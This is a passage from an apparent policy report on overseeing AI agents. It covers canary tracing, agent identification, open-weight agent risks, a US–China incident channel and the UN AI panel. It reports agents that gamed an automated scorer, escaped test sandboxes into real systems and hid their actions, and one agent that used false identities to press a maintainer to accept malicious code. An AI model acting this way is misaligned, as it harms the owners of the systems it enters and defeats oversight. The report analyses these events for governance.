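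*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. An investigator places a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the session responsible. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. A second kind is encoded in the meaning of a passage, so paraphrasing does not remove it, and an operator who filters it out makes the agent worse at its task.

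This approach does not require a universal register or constantly expose every agent's identity. But the investigator must reach the agent while it is still reading input, and find a provider that has records and is willing to search them.

### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents identify themselves in a way that a website can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven published a stable browser label and a list of internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six made their traffic resemble a person's by using Chrome-like browser labels and home or local internet addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from by checking the signature against a public key.

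For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent told people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Ten agents showed users detailed traces of their actions, while twelve offered no monitoring of use or only notified users when they reached a limit.

These figures describe what companies had made public. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. Some agents may therefore do better than the index suggests, or worse than their documentation indicates.

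The index also contains evidence that some companies prefer not to identify their agents. The developer Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past systems that block bots. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argued that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant and need not obey the instructions that websites give to automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. Agents that identify themselves are easier to block, so a company that voluntarily labels its agents may lose business to a competitor that does not.

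Work on common standards grew quickly in 2026. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards, started a group on trust and identity for people and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. Its committee on security standards has 25 projects on agents, up from eight a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (November 2026). In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to agents. All of this work is preparatory and does not show how many agents now carry identifiers. Biometric Update notes that a standard can define how to authenticate an agent, but governments have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

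### Agents that no frontier developer runs

Most of these measures rely on a company that operates the model. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it themselves. The developer then cannot see the agent's actions, attach an identifier to the agent or switch it off.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo they wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act. They are less worried by the escape of OpenAI's agents than by a demonstration in June 2026 by researchers at the University of Toronto. The researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. A law that covers only developers of very large models gives the state little information about such an attack.

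The memo also draws on a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,000 agent tools, software that lets agents do things such as send payments. In Matias and Zhang's account, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of such tools by early 2026. About half of the downloads were of tools meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many supported finance and business operations. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one person may try a tool and abandon it while a company runs another all day. But they suggest that monitoring only a handful of frontier developers would miss a lot of activity.

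Matias and Zhang would define risky agents by their autonomy, their tools and where people use them, because none of these can be inferred from training compute. They would also extend incident reporting to the whole supply chain, which could include the company that hosts a model for download, the maker of a payment tool, the business that runs the agent and the cloud provider. To encourage reporting, they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest rules.

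A wider duty would cover many small firms that lack the staff of OpenAI or Google. It would be easier to justify for agents that can spend money, control accounts or enter sensitive systems than for every hobbyist's program.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous locally run agents are. An engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models on computers costing less than $5,000 are "really not that smart", and rising memory prices may push serious users towards cloud companies. Judging by the Toronto worm, though, an agent may not need to be very smart to do damage. Bollinger and colleagues also cite a study of 8,608 open models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

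Larger deployments are easier to find because running thousands of capable agents takes a lot of computing power, which most businesses rent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud providers could help oversee these deployments. Some proposals for an international treaty go further and would monitor the chips themselves. For a single agent on a home computer, the only evidence may be a complaint from someone it dealt with. Public databases of AI incidents accept such complaints, but no government or company has promised to investigate them.

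### Evasion and surveillance

Criminals will not put identifiers on their agents, and an escaped agent may remove or avoid its identifier. Identifiers can still help if important services refuse agents that lack them. A bank could block payments by agents without identifiers, which would give honest developers a reason to adopt the system. Agents that imitate people could still get through, and the bank might respond by asking everyone for stronger proof that they are human. Customers who do not use agents would then lose some privacy too.

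Logs raise a more direct problem for privacy. If an agent reads someone's email, pays their bills and books their medical appointments, its logs record much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few companies. A government or a company could abuse its access to that activity.

One proposal is to collect more data only where the risk is higher, and to give each authority no more than it needs. A regulator might receive totals or records without names. To see a named user's records, it would have to show a compelling need and perhaps persuade an independent adjudicator. Another option is to let users, or representatives accountable to them, decide who may use the data. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission provides a precedent for thresholds, since it collects identifying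 information about traders only when their transactions exceed a certain amount.

How long to keep logs is the hardest choice. Some business customers pay for services that store nothing, and when Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's version deleted records after 72 hours. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its records of old training and evaluation runs. Those runs involved no customers, so keeping records of developers' own tests for a long time would do little harm to the public's privacy. For agents that serve the public, a shorter period would be easier to defend, combined with an order to preserve particular records once somebody reports an incident.

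The international body proposed in *Signals in the Noise* needs tighter limits than the plan includes. Bollinger and colleagues exclude deliberate human misuse from their subject, yet they would eventually monitor unusual financial activity and attempts by extremists to get access to AI. This would involve watching people, as police and intelligence agencies do, and would need the courts and oversight that are supposed to restrain those agencies. A safer design would leave the logs with the companies that already hold them and let a public body request one agent's records after a complaint. However, that design would be worse at detecting patterns across several companies and countries, and detecting them is the main reason for having an international monitor.

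## The incident channel between the United States and China

An international monitor that traced an agent across a border would still need someone in the other country to take its warning seriously. Getting a warning taken seriously is hardest between the United States and China, because each accuses the other of hacking its infrastructure. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened.

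### What the two governments agreed

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

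Both contain the same two items on AI: a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is nearly identical, apart from the date of the next exchange ("by" November in the American text, "in" November in the Chinese) and the name of the technology. The American text has an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and records that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text keeps to "AI". Beijing's foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

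Neither text defines an incident or specifies who will staff the channel, how quickly a government must use it, or what that government must disclose. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted these gaps the day after the summit. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash would count as an incident.

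### From the September summit to December

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two trade teams discussed AI just before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led that first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. American and Chinese officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration, but those talks had no second round.

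In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said of the channel only that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reports the same passage as describing a channel the two countries "are establishing", so by either account it was not yet finished.

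Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, and Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks does not mention military decisions. None of these accounts reports that the channel had opened.

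UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The fullest public account of what the Chinese side wanted from the November dialogue is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account with links to Chinese state television. It cites someone involved in the negotiations. The agenda would include agreeing on a shared scale of risk and on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The two sides would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. These are the right questions, but the source is unofficial and does not commit Beijing to raising them.

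### An agent in a power company's network

An imaginary case shows why the details matter. At two in the morning, engineers at a Chinese electricity company find an intruder using an administrator's password. The intruder is reading files about the control of substations and has changed nothing so far. Its traffic comes from rented servers in the United States.

The intruder could be American intelligence preparing for sabotage, criminals, or an AI agent that has strayed from a developer's test. The last possibility became plausible in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal while looking for statistics on skin medicines. The server logs might look much the same in all three cases. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times, that it is "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other"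 that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

The company can disconnect the affected systems without knowing whose agent is involved. But the Chinese government needs the channel to decide whether to retaliate or put its forces on alert, and it might want an answer by morning.

Beijing's message should include the time, the type of system, the addresses the traffic came from and perhaps a fragment of text the agent left behind. Beijing should also ask whether Washington can identify the operator and stop the agent. It does not need to reveal how the company detected the intrusion, because that information would be useful to an American intelligence service.

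An official in Washington then has to find the operator. The cloud company can look up which customer rented the servers, and the customer can search its records for the run. This would probably take longer than the plan allows. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents. After four hours, an honest reply may therefore be that the government did not order the intrusion and is still asking companies about it. If Washington simply denied responsibility and a developer found a week later that its agent was behind the intrusion, Beijing would have reason to distrust the next denial.

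If Washington does find the developer, its reply should reassure Beijing only to the extent that an attacker would have been unlikely to send the same one. An attacker could easily call the intrusion an accident. Stopping the agent at an announced time would help by showing that the Americans control it, but an intelligence service could also halt its own operation on schedule. A full list of the accounts, passwords and servers that the agent used is better evidence, because a spy who handed it over would lose the way back in. Beijing could compare the list with its own logs, though a missing entry would not prove bad faith, since OpenAI's first list of the Australian systems was also incomplete.

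An attacker could also use the channel to gain several hours by claiming an accident and promising details by noon, so Beijing should keep its systems disconnected while it waits. Details of how the agent got in could help the receiver attack others who use the same software. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and some American researchers believe that intelligence agencies see these reports. The first message could therefore give the victim what it needs to remove the agent, and the technical explanation could follow once the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

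The case is harder if US officials find a Chinese developer's agent in an American power company. US agencies have said since 2023 that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, has hidden in American infrastructure to prepare for sabotage. Officials would start by suspecting that the agent was there for the same purpose, and a brief assurance from Beijing would probably not change their minds.

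### The hotline and the nuclear accident convention

Two older arrangements offer models. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which an important letter from the Soviet leader took about half a day to reach the White House in full. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge for almost three days.

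| | 1963 hotline | 1986 convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | An emergency, as either leader judges it | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Undefined "incidents" |
| Who is at each end | Staffed terminals serving the two leaders | Named national contacts and the International Atomic Energy Agency, reachable at all times | Not announced |
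| How fast | At once | "Forthwith" | Not announced |
| What a message contains | Whatever the sender writes | Time, place, nature, likely cause, size of the release, weather and protective measures | Not announced |
| How the receiver can check it | Encryption confirms the sender, but nothing confirms the content | Other countries can measure radiation | Not announced |

The hotline was a teleprinter, though people often imagine it as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully, and operators sent test messages every hour. It was useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. US carrier aircraft headed towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that they were going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could see the aircraft but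 could not see their purpose. An AI agent in a foreign network creates the same kind of uncertainty. A government may be less able to explain the agent than Johnson was to explain his aircraft, because it may not know that a company's agent exists.

The convention is a better model for the contents of a message. Its list of what to report could easily be adapted for agents: when the agent escaped, which model it ran on, what its task was, which systems it reached and what the developer has done to stop it. China and the United States are both parties to the convention, so each has already accepted a duty to warn other countries about one kind of accident on its territory.

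It depends, however, on other countries being able to detect radiation from an accident, and agents leave no comparable physical trace. A Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. A government has less to gain from silence when it knows its neighbours will measure the radiation. An agent's traffic can pass through rented servers in several countries and may never be traced to its developer. Even when other countries detect radiation, the government responsible may still deny an accident. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which later research traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

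### Calls that nobody answered

The United States has struggled to reach China during past military incidents, which is a reason to be wary of relying on a new channel. After a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing tried for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call and China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

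Regular meetings have stopped for political reasons too. The two militaries have discussed safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, but the talks lapsed in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

The military contacts are now working. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and that the maritime talks ran from 18 to 20 November. The September summit also produced a promise to conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But the channel would matter most when relations are bad, and these meetings took place during a good period.

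The AI channel faces the same danger because it grew out of the trade talks and could end if either side suspended them. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Giving technical staff standing permission to reply would make the channel more resilient, because they would not have to ask a minister whether the political climate was right. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a similar point in its title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

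Trust also depends on which agencies staff the channel. The NSA is one of the agencies that ask American developers for details of incidents, but it also spies on China, so Beijing would have reason to treat its requests as attempts to gather intelligence. Civilian cybersecurity bodies would be better contacts, even if intelligence agencies read the messages later.

### What each government learns from its own companies

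The two governments may be unable to share incidents that their companies don't have to report to them. American developers have few binding duties to report an agent's breakout if it causes no severe harm, so the US government might first learn from China that an American agent is in a Chinese network.

China has stricter reporting rules, but they seem to have a similar gap. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report any cybersecurity incident above the lowest of four grades within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. The electricity company in the example would probably have to report quickly. But the measures concern harm to the operator's own systems and data, so they do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent has entered someone else's network abroad. China's 2023 rules on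 generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and many of the 2026 breakouts began in tests of such systems.

Once Beijing knows which company to ask, it can compel an answer more easily than Washington can, because Chinese law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. But this does not help if nobody has noticed that an agent has escaped, and a company that fears punishment may keep quiet. Washington then cannot tell whether Beijing is hiding an escape or does not know about it.

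These gaps are common elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* reports an assessment of 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was also evidently weak. The assessment used public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed arrangements that governments keep secret.

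The same report shows how a disagreement over definitions could keep incidents from being reported through the channel. It defines an AI incident as an event that causes a consequence such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure or loss of property. The American guidance on control incidents does not require harm, so the agent that only read files would count under it but might not under the report's definition. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, but its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

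A narrow, common trigger for reporting would avoid much of this argument. Each country could require its developers to tell the government within hours of learning that an agent had entered, or tried to enter, a foreign system without permission. If the system was in the other country, the government would then warn its counterpart. No one would have to prove harm or agree on what loss of control means. The rule would be difficult to enforce without a way to check compliance, such as the inspectors in one proposed treaty.

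### The case for a thin channel

LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction", which is convincing as a modest claim. A hotline could get a question to someone able to answer it, though it would not prevent a breakout or prove that one was accidental. Communication can be slow even between a company and a friendly government. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

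The channel would also let a government explain itself before the other had committed to a response. Officials who have publicly accused a rival find it hard to accept an innocent explanation later. The channel also requires little political compromise, because neither government would have to restrain its developers. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

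A channel that exists only on paper could do harm. Once both governments have announced it, silence after an intrusion looks like a refusal to answer, whereas without a channel it may mean that nobody knew whom to call. The two governments could address this with little effort by naming duty officers, sending regular test messages and promising to acknowledge every question within an hour, even if the answer takes days. They could start before they agree on what counts as an incident.

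## The United Nations scientific panel and dialogue on AI

A channel between the United States and China leaves out every other country whose systems a stray agent might enter. The United Nations has created two bodies in which those countries can take part, though neither can inspect a developer or order it to stop anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups.

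### What the founding resolution allows

The UN General Assembly established both bodies in a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must produce one summary report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. Its reports should inform policy without prescribing it and may not cover military AI. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand documents or test models and contains nothing about access to companies' data.

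The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be UN staff. Employees of AI companies are eligible, but every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people were considered, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio co-wrote, with Cohen, the article that argues for a ban on long-term planning agents, and Ressa is a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

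The resolution provides no new money. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and governments, foundations and companies may contribute voluntarily if their contributions are made public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the Panel's work. Bollinger and colleagues would forbid developers from funding the international body they propose for monitoring agents.

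### The first report and the first Dialogue

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, it found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions and growing evidence of cases in which they do not. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are also lacking. On who has the technology, The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes a count of 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The Panel calls the institutions that could independently assess such models "embryonic". It expects to publish a fuller report in 2027.

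Ressa told reporters that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That requirement makes the report harder to dismiss, but it may also lead the Panel to leave out a danger that only some specialists foresee. The Panel could instead report such a danger as a point of disagreement, since it says its mandate covers disagreements among scientists as well as consensus.

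The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries.

The Dialogue's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging in four areas. The first two are the promise of AI for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. Some speakers made narrower proposals. In a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica suggests that countries agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk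 and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue. This would help a country in Australia's position, which now has to interpret whatever a foreign developer chooses to write.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the Dialogue closed.

### What the Panel made of the breach

On 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended, the Panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition is much broader than the takeover Cohen describes, because the agent need not end up in charge of anything. The Panel presents the breach as a warning of one route to losing control.

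In the press release, Bengio lists three conditions that could lead there: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In July, the goal was to fool an automated scorer, the ability was skill at hacking, and the environment was a sandbox with a way out to the internet. Bengio adds that the conditions met "in a real system, not a laboratory". The servers at Hugging Face were real, but the agents came from OpenAI's own tests.

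The brief distinguishes two kinds of failure in passages quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. In the first, a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. In the second, an agent competently pursues a goal that its user does not share, and more competence makes it better at pursuing that goal.

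The immediate lesson the Panel draws is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, with failures in network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring and response. The more serious lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The evidence for the first lesson is much better. The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, the investigation by METR and Redwood, and wider research. The investigation did not cover the effects of training, so the Panel's conclusion about training must rest mostly on other studies, such as those of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The conclusion may well be right, but the breach illustrates it more than it tests it.

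The Panel reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is the best argument for having an international body examine them.

### The climate panel as a test

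António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Panel's first meeting that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. A scientific body can provide shared facts even if it has no powers. Without them, a ministry with no AI specialists would have to choose between a developer's account of a breach and that of its critics. A shared account also gives governments the common terms they need to compare incidents or write compatible laws.

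The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done this for climate science since 1988. Like the UN's AI panel, it assesses existing research and does none of its own, but its review process is much more extensive. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to reject wording that the science does not support. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

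This process takes years, and the gaps between the IPCC's full assessments have grown from five years to nine. It also misses some errors, such as the 2007 assessment's false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. But a government that has approved a summary line by line finds it awkward to dispute the facts afterwards. Neither the UN nor its member states approve the AI panel's findings. This protects the panel's independence and let it publish a brief within weeks of the METR and Redwood report, but it leaves governments uncommitted to anything in the brief.

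The IPCC's influence on treaties is fairly clear. Its first assessment, in 1990, informed the UN climate convention of 1992, and its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming gave many governments the basis for their net-zero targets. Its influence on emissions is much less clear. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen more than 60% since 1990, and nobody can say how much higher they would be without the reports. Governments can also ignore or abandon the process. In 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming the 1.5 °C report, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. A shared account of the facts can therefore help governments that already want to negotiate, but it doesn't create the will to do so.

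AI is a harder subject for such a body in two respects. One is that AI changes quickly, so even a yearly report can miss the main event of its year by ten days. Short briefs are a sensible response, though they allow less time for review. The Panel released its brief on the breach as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post corrected versions.

The other is that companies hold the evidence. Any laboratory with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and climate scientists share their data widely. But if OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood access, the Panel would have had little to assess except the companies' own statements.

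AI is easier to address than climate change in another respect. Cutting emissions requires action by most of the world's economies, whereas companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A report that convinced those two governments could change a great deal, but the United States opposes the Panel.

### The Safety Report and the AI institutes

Two older arrangements outside the UN also produce shared evidence about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the second edition of a survey that governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, run its secretariat. Its team found a yearly report too slow, so it issued updates between editions. The second update, the *International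 AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio cited the rapid rise of autonomous agents when asked what had changed between the two main editions.

The second arrangement is an international network of government AI institutes that test models themselves. It began work in November 2024 and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later.

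| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A yearly report and short briefs | A yearly report and updates | Testing methods and joint tests |
| Main users | All UN member states | Governments, especially those at the AI summits | Government testers |
| Members | 40 experts from 37 countries, including the United States and China | More than 100 experts, with advisers whom governments and international bodies nominate | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US |
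| Evidence | Existing research and public disclosures | Existing research | Its members' own tests |

The Panel and the Safety Report overlap, and because Bengio helps to lead both, agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right. The Panel covers more subjects, and it has more political standing because the General Assembly appointed it. The Safety Report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI. The Panel could save effort by using the Safety Report for technical questions and concentrating on incidents and on countries that the summits leave out.

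The network's third joint exercise, in July 2025, was its first on agents. Singapore's institute led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and members ran these in several languages. The British institute led tests on hacking. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank the models. Testers compared how choices such as the number of attempts an agent gets can change its score, and read transcripts to see why it passed or failed. Without this work, one country may find an agent safe only because its testers gave it less time.

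Institutes also discover incidents in their own tests. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the outside world in 10 of 122 runs in the British institute's July 2026 tests. One agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The article argues that there is still no common international record of such failures and near misses.

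### Who wants the UN to do more

The UN General Assembly created the Panel without a vote. In February 2026, the United States called for a vote on appointing the members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

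The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, but its position has changed with the administration. Calling the Panel "overreach" is unconvincing, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and so cannot regulate anyone. The underlying worry is what might follow. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

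China took the opposite side at that meeting. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The UN also suits China's interests because China does not belong to the network of AI institutes, while in the General Assembly each country has one vote and China often acts with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries. In 2025 China also proposed another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which might be based in Shanghai.

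Countries outside the leading two want a say because the models reach them too. Developing countries fear falling too far behind to catch up, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Dialogue, said in UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*. On the day the Panel's brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The declaration calls for states to explore setting up an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

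However, supporters of the UN do not always want to control agents. In consultations before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A stronger UN programme might therefore spend more on computing and training for poorer countries than on overseeing frontier developers.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting for 15 December 2026, and the second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings would feed into a review of the UN's digital agreements in September 2027, when the Assembly may also reconsider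 the Panel's terms.

### What confidential incident data would require

The Panel may already consult outside experts informally, and Guterres has encouraged people from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with it. But without rules on secrecy, a company would be sensible to tell the Panel only what it was willing to have published.

The panel's mandate covers existing research, so the General Assembly would first have to widen it to include unpublished reports. The United States has no veto there, but it could discourage American agencies and companies from contributing. Domestic laws would also have to allow the reports to be shared with the UN. California's law, for example, does not list the UN among the bodies that may receive its incident reports.

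The panel's 40 part-time experts, spread across 37 countries, should not all receive descriptions of how to break out of a sandbox. A small group with no ties to developers could read the reports on secure premises. The UN has one legal advantage as a host: a 1946 convention makes documents it holds inviolable. A plaintiff could not obtain the UN's copy through a court, but could still seek the company's own copy.

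Nuclear regulators offer a precedent. Since the early 1980s they have exchanged reports on events at power plants through a system that the International Atomic Energy Agency now runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Only participating countries can read the reports, but the agencies publish summaries of the lessons. The system works because national regulators can require plant operators to report events to them. American regulators still lack that power for most AI breakouts.

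The Panel would also have to publish conclusions that readers could not check. It could reduce this problem by stating how many incidents it had seen, from how many countries and companies, and where its members disagreed. Government institutes could supply the first reports from failures in their own tests, such as the ten British runs, since they already hold those records.

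## A proposed treaty with inspections

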